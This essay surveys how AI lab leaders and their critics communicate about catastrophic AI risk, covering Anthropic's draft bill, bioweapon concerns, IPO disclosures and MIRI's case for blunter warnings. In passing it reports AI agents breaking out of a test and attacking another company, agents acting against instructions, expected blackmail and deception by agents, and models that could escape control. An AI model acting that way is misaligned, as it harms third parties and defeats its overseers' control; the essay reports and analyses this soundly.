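The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, puts the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model.

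*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) shows how the court procedure favours the developer. The judge would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

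Under the draft, labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and would never let the department set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

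Critics compared all this with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. It also overrides many state AI laws, but it sets standards for evaluators and makes a dangerous model easier to block. Hashim credits Anthropic with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the use of AI to do AI research, but concludes that its business interests outweighed its concern for safety.

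Many people were shocked that the draft defined a catastrophe as 50 deaths, but this complaint was less fair than the others because California's AI laws use the same figures. In California, the number helps to define the risks that a company's safety plan must cover. The draft would use it in a new way, to determine whether the government could stop a model at all.

The draft was also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had said four months earlier. In June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), the company had asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the proposals Anthropic published that month as an attempt to set the terms of the debate in Congress. The October draft would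 have let the government block models, but that power would have been very hard to use.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had asked what the June proposals would look like as a bill, that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, and that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept.

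Anthropic's draft is poor evidence for Sacks's charge. A company that wanted to crush small competitors would ask for strict licensing, expensive tests and a regulator that could hold up a rival's model. The draft had cheap tests, no licences and a regulator that had to go to court, and its protections would have benefited OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. The draft is much better evidence of the more ordinary kind of capture, in which an industry gets itself a weak regulator. The theory that Anthropic wants whatever suits it at the time could rescue Sacks's charge, but it doesn't predict much because it fits strict and lax rules equally well.

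Most of the draft's angriest critics think the danger is real, and they didn't conclude that Anthropic should warn less. Even if capture were proven, that would only be a reason to keep the company out of the drafting. Legislators who distrust Anthropic's bill still need to know what the company's models can do before they can write a better one.

### Alarm as a harm in itself

The other argument for warning less is that frightening people may lead to violence, whatever anyone's motives. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The authorities accused a 20-year-old man from Texas and found a manifesto that warned of human extinction and threatened murder. In a separate attack, somebody fired 13 bullets into the house of an Indiana city councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a sign reading "no data centers".

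Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, responded by asking people to be careful about what they said. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, quotes him as saying that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Lehane objected to two extremes, the people who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours in a beach house and the "doomers" who have a very dark view of humanity. He wanted the companies to explain how AI would be good for people and their families.

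Lehane has a point about consequences, but the two attacks support it unevenly. The sign in Indiana was about data centres, which people oppose for reasons that include their electricity bills. The manifesto in the Altman case was about extinction, but its author could have met that idea in a film, in an interview with Hinton or in the 2023 statement that Altman signed. The idea would still have been widespread if the labs had gone quiet. Lehane is also an interested party, since OpenAI sells AI and benefits when people like it. Amodei is an interested party too, and that doesn't make either of them wrong. OpenAI did not follow Lehane's advice for long, and by September Altman was one of the executives raising the alarm.

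Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker singled out Amodei, accusing him of turning the public against AI. Baker said this had increased opposition to data centres and might cause the United States to lose its lead over other countries. Amodei answered that the real problem was a lack of trust. Researchers can use polls and experiments to test whether warnings change public opinion at all.

In August 2026, Hannah Wong, who had led communications at OpenAI until the start of that year, said companies should stop publishing long essays and do "more showing and less telling", according to The National. Her criticism covered optimistic essays as well as gloomy ones, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had published an optimistic one of more than 6,000 words a few weeks earlier. She said executives lose credibility when they promise opportunities for everybody and then lay off a couple of thousand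 people.

This is good advice for selling a benefit, because a company can show a patient whom its product has helped. It is harder to follow when warning of a disaster that hasn't happened. The closest a lab can come is a test, and the stories about GPT-4 and blackmail show that a test can frighten people as much as any essay.

### What airlines stopped advertising

Airlines have had to sell flights to some customers who fear dying on them. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) draws on the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s American carriers had unwritten rules against advertisements with mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work, any of which might make a reader think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s and advertised its security while hijackers and bombers were threatening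 transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. According to the aviation security expert Glen Winn, the disaster convinced the whole industry to give up the word "safe".

Gioino argues that mentioning a danger makes people picture it, even when the purpose is to reassure them. She thinks Amodei's warnings impress engineers, corporate buyers and investors, who take them as a sign of diligence, but make everyone else think all AI is unsafe. Her example is an Anthropic television advertisement in which a voice asked whether people could trust AI, over pictures of tombstones, a house on fire, somebody sleeping rough and facial-recognition software scanning a crowd. Altman said he thought at first that it was satire.

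This is hard to fault as advice about television advertising, but it is a much weaker case for silence. By Gioino's own account, airlines moved safety out of their advertisements and into the pre-flight briefing, so passengers still heard about it. The equivalent for a lab would be to remove the tombstones from its advertisements and keep publishing the system card.

The Pan Am story may even support the opposite view. The company's mistake was to reassure customers that they were secure while the threats were mounting, which is closer to what Lehane and Baker recommend than to anything Amodei has done.

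### Prosperity and doom in one appearance

By October 2026 the complaint had reached both parties in Congress. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and White House advisers saw the heads of the AI companies as a political liability and wanted them to just build their products safely and keep quiet. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" as it tried to sell the public on AI's value.

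More specifically, the lawmakers complained that executives swing between predictions of prosperity and doom, sometimes within a single appearance. Clark does this in his essay, where he calls himself a true technology optimist in one section and says he is deeply afraid in the next.

This is not a contradiction, since an ability that helps the bank can also help the thief. Surgeons also tell patients that an operation could cure or kill them, but they give the odds, describe what will happen without the operation, and let the patient decide. Voters who hear an AI executive promise cures and warn of extinction usually get no agreed odds and no alternative, and nobody asks for their consent. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, made a similar complaint to Curi, saying that executives like Altman want the world to accept some bad things for the sake of the benefits. He concluded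 that billionaires should not be making such decisions.

Promising prosperity while warning of catastrophe is especially awkward for politicians. A senator who repeats the promise has to explain to voters why the man who made it also talks about catastrophe, and one who repeats the warning has to explain why the company is still allowed to operate. The combination suits the companies better, because the promise gives them a reason to build and the warning makes them look responsible while they do it.

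But some people would be worse off if the executives took Washington's advice and said nothing. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model can break into banks. An early warning would save the banks $10 billion if the model can do this, and cost them $200 million in needless work if it can't. Warning them therefore avoids an expected loss of $500 million at an expected cost of $190 million, so the lab should speak even though the model probably can't break in. Silence is the better choice only if the chance is below about 2%.

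The calculation works because a bank can act on the warning. Most people who hear that AI may kill everyone can only worry or vote. Lehane's argument is therefore more persuasive against frightening talk that gives its audience nothing to do than against a specific warning to someone who can act. Administration officials seem to have felt this difference. In the same month that Washington was telling AI executives to talk less, some officials were furious that Anthropic had not told them sooner about safety incidents involving government websites.

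## The labs' case for speaking openly about danger

The labs argue that the risks of AI are real enough to plan for, that developers see the evidence before anyone else, and that people have a right to know about a serious risk that somebody else is imposing on them. They conclude that developers should speak, even if some listeners suspect them of advertising. Officials who are furious that a company warned them too late already accept most of this argument, because they think that whoever learns of a danger should tell the people it threatens.

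"Real enough to plan for" is a weaker claim than critics often assume, because planning doesn't require certainty. A town with a 1% chance of flooding each year still builds a flood wall. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine advising a head of state on national security when a new country appears. Its 50 million inhabitants are all more capable than any Nobel laureate and think ten times as fast as everyone else. He expects a competent adviser to call this perhaps the most serious threat in a century. The story doesn't show that such AI is coming, and Amodei says it could be a year or two away or considerably further off.

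Developers do see some of the evidence first. OpenAI designed its first reasoning model to hide from users the reasoning it writes out before answering. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that the company is less and less able to rely on this reasoning to check models for misbehaviour. Hardly anyone outside the company could have discovered that. Labs have no such advantage in predicting what terrorists will want or how parliaments will react, so the argument supports their reports about models better than their forecasts about society.

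The right to know is familiar from other industries. A chemical plant that stores poisonous gas ought to tell its neighbours, who never agreed to the risk, and its motives for telling them hardly matter. But the neighbours also need to know which gas it is and what to do if it leaks. By that standard, Jacob Coxon's resignation thread was a poor warning. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that the thread offered no proof and nothing specific for regulators to act on, though she was glad that an insider had spoken.

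Speaking openly about danger invites suspicion. After Anthropic publicised a cyberattack that used AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to Fortune. Under the labs' argument, a company has to put up with such suspicion, just as a chemical plant that warned its neighbours of a danger would have to if they suspected it of trying to buy their houses cheaply.

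### Amodei's three rules

A duty to warn doesn't settle how loudly to do it. Amodei's essay opens with three rules on the subject.

The first rule is to avoid doomerism. He means both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He thinks some of the least sensible people got the most attention in 2023 and 2024 by borrowing the language of religion and science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and by 2025 AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving political decisions. The rule is partly tactical and partly aimed at campaigners who find the labs' tone too mild.

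He also tells people to acknowledge uncertainty, because AI may not advance as fast as he expects, and the risks may never materialise even if it does. In a footnote, he adds that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be able to find evidence of a lack of danger.

The last rule is to "intervene as surgically as possible". Amodei is happy for companies to restrain themselves, but he points out that laws can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks, and those people may be right. He would start with laws that make labs disclose what they know, and add stricter ones if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

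Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, largely approves of the rules. But he objects that Amodei carefully defines "powerful AI" at the start and then does not maintain the distinction, so someone who reads an excerpt may think ordinary software deserves the same treatment. He also reports that start-ups dispute whether the revenue exemptions in laws like SB 53 spare them the burden.

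Amodei does not always follow the essay's advice. He warns that humanity may "succumb to slavery and destruction", and writes that if progress continues on its present curve, "it cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He later complained that clips on social media make him sound gloomier than he is. The clips are probably unfair, but he has given their editors many gloomy statements to choose from.

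### Biological weapons, from mechanism to defence

The rules are easier to judge when applied to a single risk. Amodei worries more about biology than about any other way people could use AI for destruction.

Amodei observes that a mass killing needs both motive and ability, which rarely occur in the same person. Somebody who can make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. A capable enough model could give the loner the expert's skill. Amodei is thinking less of facts that anyone could look up than of help over weeks or months, like technical support talking a customer through a computer fault.

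Amodei presents the evidence as replies to sceptics, who said in 2023 that everything a model knew about pathogens was already on Google. He answers that important practical know-how was never there, and that by the end of that year models were more helpful than Google with some steps. Sceptics then said models could explain the theory but not help anyone get a weapon. By mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, and the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. Other barriers are weak too. In an MIT study he cites, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

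Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that few people capable of using this help would want to. A pathogen may infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at chosen victims, and the months of careful work would bore most violent people. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he calls the lack of motive "very flimsy protection", because the motive only has to arise once.

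As a first defence, Anthropic runs a classifier, a second program that detects and blocks answers about bioweapons. In some models it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. A rival could save that money by leaving the classifier out, so Amodei also wants legislation, starting with disclosure and followed by narrow rules on bioweapons, for which he thinks the time may be approaching. He also supports compulsory screening of DNA orders and research on vaccines and air purification. He doesn't expect too much of the research, because people have to organise a vaccination campaign while the pathogen spreads by itself.

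The essay applies the rules well. It gives a cause that readers can examine and an objection that might defeat it, and it proposes less burdensome remedies first. Its numbers are weaker, because Anthropic made the key measurement itself and the essay doesn't give the likelihood before the models doubled or tripled it.

Suppose 200 people would attempt an attack over ten years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 2%. If AI models tripled everyone's odds, it would rise to about 6%, and if they also led ten times as many people to try, it would rise to about 45%. Most of the danger in this example comes from the number of people who try, which Amodei admits is the least certain part of the argument.

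### The August reply

In August 2026 Amodei replied on X to Gavin Baker, an investor who had accused him of turning the public against AI. Amodei agreed that the public viewed AI negatively but blamed a "crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", for reasons that go back decades (quoted in Willison, 2026).

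If that is right, a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" won't help. Amodei thinks the promise to cure cancer has become a cliché that most people find deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer", he writes, and he says the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered such benefits. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes the end of the post, where Amodei argues that honesty about risk is right in itself and does no more harm to public trust than ignoring dangers that people "instinctively understand are real".

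Amodei's point about advertising is persuasive, since people who already expect a trick are unlikely to trust a cheerful film about cancer. But they will suspect the industry's warnings too, so his diagnosis also explains why so many of them hear the warnings as marketing. His remedy is also slow, because testing a new drug takes years. He expects powerful AI within a few years, so he will have to give most of his warnings before the cures arrive.

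### Altman before and during the share sales

Altman's language was once more extreme than Amodei's. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He explained that a machine might wipe out humans while pursuing some other goal, without hating them, just as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill. That June, he told an interviewer that AI would most likely destroy the world, but that some "great companies" would come first, as Galef (2015) recorded in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*.

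Altman was still talking this way ten years later. In a July 2025 podcast interview, he said that "no one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*). He also likened the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, and imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking, "what have we done?"

Altman's emphasis changed in April 2026, after the attack on his home. He wrote that fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* found this hollow from someone who had spent a decade warning about AI. The same column quotes a memo to staff from Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, who evidently thought that optimism sold better. She wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the rule of a small elite, and that OpenAI's "positive message"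 would win.

By then both companies were preparing to sell shares, and both chief executives became more optimistic about jobs. Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. By August 2026, according to Ma, he was calling AI a multiplier of output. Altman backed away from his own prediction of mass job losses in May, saying that people care about dealing with other people at work. TIME's *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen* noted that the share sales were approaching.

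Their warnings of catastrophe did not soften in the same way. In September Amodei said that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, which has more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. Some of that length surely comes from lawyers guarding against lawsuits.

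Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have swapped roles in their product announcements. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might wrongly interrupt their work. Anthropic promised that its safeguards would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often.

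So the companies did not simply become quieter or louder as the share sales approached. They may have treated jobs and catastrophe differently partly because mass unemployment could follow even if the product works as advertised, which makes it awkward to mention to a customer's staff. But the executives may also have changed their minds about jobs, and the timing doesn't rule that out.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on losing control

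The labs also differ in how they describe the same danger. All three of the following passages from 2026 concern the risk that people lose control of AI systems:

| Speaker | The danger | The remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic, January | A real risk, but neither inevitable nor "even probable, from first principles" | Disclosure laws first, stricter rules if the evidence worsens |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind, July | Something "on the horizon" that will need "robust safeguards" | A standards body that tests models before release |
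| Pachocki, OpenAI, September | No lab can responsibly continue at full speed "for much longer" | Voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards exist, then compulsory ones |

Pachocki is the most alarmed of the three. He describes AI as "grown more than designed" and expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards.

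Hassabis's tone in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* is very different from the other labs'. He predicts a "new golden age" and recommends "cautious optimism". He names cyberattacks, nuclear and biological threats and loss of control in a few sentences, and he never mentions extinction, although he signed the 2023 statement about it. Google's shares were already publicly traded, so a coming share sale can't explain his tone.

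Hassabis' proposal is stricter than his mild tone suggests. The standards body would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, no frontier model could go on sale in the United States without passing, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted it running within months. Amodei's essay is far more frightening, yet in January he was asking for much less, which suggests that an executive's tone is a poor guide to how much regulation they will accept.

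### Why they keep building

The hardest question for the labs is why anyone who believes these warnings keeps building AI. A lab could stop, just as a chemical plant that warns its neighbours about a dangerous gas could stop making it.

Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". In a statement that Frazier quotes, the company says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the work to developers who care less about safety. In his essay, Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, "others will do so nearly as fast", and if every democratic country stopped, authoritarian ones would continue. He wants to deny those countries advanced chips, which might give democracies a few years to build more carefully.

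Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them for defence, for example to secure computer systems before hostile agents break in. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because its answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument isn't quite circular if someone else will build dangerous AI anyway, but then it depends on the same premise as Anthropic's bet. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

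One objection is that every competitor can make the same argument. If five labs each keep building because they believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. The argument has also helped create new competitors. Fear of what DeepMind might do was part of the case for founding OpenAI. Amodei later left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the dangers seriously enough, and he then co-founded Anthropic.

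Being the most careful lab is not enough to justify the bet either. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without Anthropic. The company might reduce it to 8% by inventing safeguards that others copy, or increase it to 12% by making everyone hurry. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Amodei says that other companies have adopted parts of Anthropic's training method and that some now run classifiers against bioweapons, which is some evidence of copying. But he also expects the commercial race, in which Anthropic is one of the fastest companies, to make it ever harder to concentrate on safety.

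Commercial pressure is another reason that labs keep going, according to Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. He made the comment in a personal capacity, City AM reported.

The reply best explains why one lab won't stop alone, but it gives no reason to oppose a rule that would slow all of them. In January Amodei thought such a rule was hopeless because nobody could enforce it on authoritarian countries. By June his company was suggesting that the world might benefit from slower development, and in July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs asked Washington to help create the tools for a deliberate slowdown, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. In September Coxon asked fellow researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

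The reply is also weaker for a lab in the lead. A company that is six months ahead of its nearest careless rival can pause for three months and still be ahead. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold, as Kahn reported. It still began releasing Astra a few weeks later. Two weeks is not long, but the pause shows that a leading lab can stop for a while without losing its lead to a careless rival.

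## The view that the labs understate the danger

Some safety researchers think the labs' warnings, like their pauses, are inadequate. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, stated their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They and many of their allies find the labs' warnings far too soft. Some of this criticism comes from Anthropic's former supporters. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped to create it.

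### Misleading by omission

Suppose an executive thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, but publicly mentions only "challenges" and "responsible development". Most listeners have never heard the 10% figure, and companies use the same words about late deliveries or packaging waste, so listeners will guess that the danger is fairly ordinary. Everything the executive says may be true, but it leaves out the fact that would have changed their minds. If the executive also dismisses people who do mention the risk of extinction as doomers, listeners learn to ignore them too. The public then demands only what an ordinary risk would justify, perhaps an annual safety report.

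A 10% chance of dying within ten years is about 1% a year. For a 40-year-old American, that is roughly five times the yearly chance of dying from all other causes combined. Someone who understood this would probably consider a report an inadequate response.

The argument applies only to speakers who hold such beliefs, but many in the field do. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, cited in Fortune (2026), the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The figure rose to 10% when the question mentioned humans losing control of AI. The second figure should not be higher, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the difference suggests that wording affects even experts' answers.

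Anthropic has described the danger in very different ways, sometimes within one document. The phrases below come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which is its share prospectus, and from Amodei's January essay:

| Wording | Where it appears | What a newcomer would probably infer |
|---|---|---|
| "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" | Cover of the prospectus | The company makes something useful and is careful about it |
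| "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Risk factors in the prospectus | Products like this one could help to kill everyone |
| "Autonomy risks" | Section heading in the essay | A drone or a driverless car might malfunction |
| "exterminate humanity" | The same section of the essay | An AI system might decide to kill everyone |

The prospectus pair is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the cover states the company's legal purpose rather than describing a risk. The essay pair is better evidence, since both phrases refer to the same danger. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls the essay a mild reason to think better of Anthropic, but complains that "autonomy risks" sounds "very nice and civilized" and makes the warning easy to ignore for people who don't want to listen.

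Amodei also writes that if people act carefully, "our odds are good". His p(doom) is between 10% and 25%, so the statement is truthful, but it omits the size of the risk. Passengers would want to know before boarding that their plane had an 85% chance of landing safely, even if the pilot could truthfully call those odds good.

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was giving a personal view, thinks Anthropic should be judged by what its average statement conveys, with more weight on its most visible statements. A defender might instead point out that anyone who reads the essay will find the frightening passages. The company has no urgent warning on its front page asking people to write to Congress. When an interviewer asked Amodei for a figure, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Bensinger doubts that anybody outside the field knows what that means.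 Nolan reported the estimate as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which may not be exactly what Amodei meant.

Bensinger also quotes Amodei telling lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" and suggesting they approach those risks by practising on more imminent ones. This is the most damaging example, because Amodei expects powerful AI within years and lawmakers could have acted on a plainer warning.

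Mild wording can mislead specialists too. Bensinger had taken the philosopher William MacAskill to be fairly relaxed about AI, although MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, corrected him, saying he thought MacAskill put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 5% and considered the AI companies reckless. The mix-up supports the argument from omission, since an expert reader missed how serious MacAskill's estimate was because of his calm tone. It also suggests that people at MIRI sometimes interpret anything short of alarm as complacency.

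### The word "doomer"

Amodei's first rule for discussing AI risk is to avoid "doomerism", and Mowshowitz thinks Amodei uses the word as a slur. In his essay, Amodei complains of "quasi-religious" voices without naming any, so readers can't check whether the description is fair. Mowshowitz finds the complaint ironic coming from the head of a company called Anthropic, in an essay that opens with a scene from a science fiction film.

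One of Amodei's definitions of doomerism, the belief that doom is inevitable, doesn't fit Soares and Yudkowsky. They think everyone will die if somebody builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, and they wrote their book to persuade people not to build it. Amodei is more fatalistic than they are about stopping, an idea he calls "fundamentally untenable". He says believing in doom is self-fulfilling, but Bensinger replies that Amodei's dismissal of any agreement with China is a better example of a belief that could make itself true.

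They also disagree about what the pessimists believe. Amodei writes that their argument assumes an AI system "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas real models have absorbed a jumble of humanlike motives from their training. Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals doesn't matter. He used the example of a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain. A machine that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things could still use all the world's metal and electricity, and would still have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Amodei may well be right about present models, but that doesn't answer this argument unless their motives include a strong and lasting concern for people.

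Mowshowitz is less convincing about the backlash against AI safety. Amodei blames sensational voices for it, while Mowshowitz blames a coordinated campaign by economic interests and names the investor Marc Andreessen as one of its architects. Yet he concedes that the 2023 letter calling for a pause was a mistake and that several bills would have covered models that were too small, so critics had some real errors to point to.

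### The case for moderation

Frightening forecasts can discredit a cause even when they are accurate. Suppose a lab warns that each of its next five models has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the estimate is right, there is a 90% chance that none of the five will cause one, and by then most people will have stopped listening. Mowshowitz notes that people treat not having died yet as proof that the danger was overblown.

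Some people have already stopped taking the warnings seriously. When the software developer Manton Reece (2026) read about the one in Anthropic's prospectus, he responded with "Yawn", said he was "so burned out on the extreme rhetoric", and put the risk to humanity at 0%. He is only one blogger, but he was bored by the plain wording that Anthropic's critics want more of. He did approve of OpenAI's decision to scrap a model over safety concerns, so a company's sacrifice impressed him more than a warning did.

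Officials can lose patience too, and they have other problems to deal with. Amodei thinks the backlash polarised the issue, which left politicians deadlocked. The extinction argument is mostly about systems more capable than those on sale, and an official who doesn't realise this may try an ordinary chatbot and decide that the person warning them is a crank.

This last point is a reason for labs to be precise rather than to soften their warnings. A lab can say plainly and carefully that today's model could not kill everyone but that one built in three years might. Soares similarly separates content from tone. He uses "cowardice" to mean leaving out the content, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

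Moderation also affects how much evidence people demand before acting. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart notes that in 2023 Anthropic said it should assume it might be facing a dangerous scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The two passages are not quite comparable, because the first was about Anthropic's own conduct and the second was largely about laws that would bind everyone. A company can reasonably hold itself to a stricter standard than it wants the law to impose. Stewart's complaint would still apply if Anthropic used the looser standard to decide whether to build its next model.

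The July 2026 letter in which lab employees asked for a way to slow down may be the best evidence of mild wording. It opens with the very gentle warning that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this "is not guaranteed". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and endorsed the text himself.

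### How people have received plain speech

Soares argues that advocates of caution misjudge their audience. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written shortly before his book came out, he says that listeners pick up the speaker's embarrassment, so if an advocate treats the fear of extinction as shameful, they will too. He recalls urging the other guests at a dinner to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a bigger worry, perhaps starting within three years.

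Soares's main evidence is the response to the book, which he and Yudkowsky sent to possible endorsers. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People to whom they had a remote personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, also responded well. He also reports that few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some praised the book in private.

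This is decent evidence that serious people will listen to a blunt argument. It is weaker evidence about what they will do, since praising a book is much easier than voting for a law, and the politicians who admired it in private would not say so in public. The endorsements also don't show how people would react to the same words from a lab, which, unlike Soares and Yudkowsky, sells the technology the book condemns.

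Soares and a friend who helped to write SB 1047 disagree about whether being blunter would have helped the bill. The Californian bill would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction and to include stronger powers. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that the bill's mildness had made it look suspicious, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He cites JD Vance's complaints as evidence. If he is right, soft language helped to create the suspicion of regulatory capture.

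He admits that the bill's failure fits both theories. The friend later said that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would accept, but still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because courage might have failed in 2023 even if it works in 2025. In October 2026, members of Congress wanted AI executives to keep quiet, which counts somewhat against Soares's argument. Unlike him, though, those executives had been promising prosperity as well as warning of doom.

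### Bengio's appeal to the labs' staff

Bengio objects less to what the labs' leaders say than to what they do. In September 2026 he briefed the United Nations Security Council on recent incidents in which AI agents had acted against instructions. The companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks, he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". By Bengio's account, Altman and Amodei gave very similar speeches there, so they did not play down the danger on that occasion.

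On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the labs. He writes that the chief executives have often spoken about the risk "and yet have not done enough to address it". He thinks the labs' safety work is failing to slow the race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model, and he doubts that governments will regulate in time. He says he is not judging those who stay, since they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he recalls playing down his colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to go on with work he loved, and he asks the staff whether they are doing the same.

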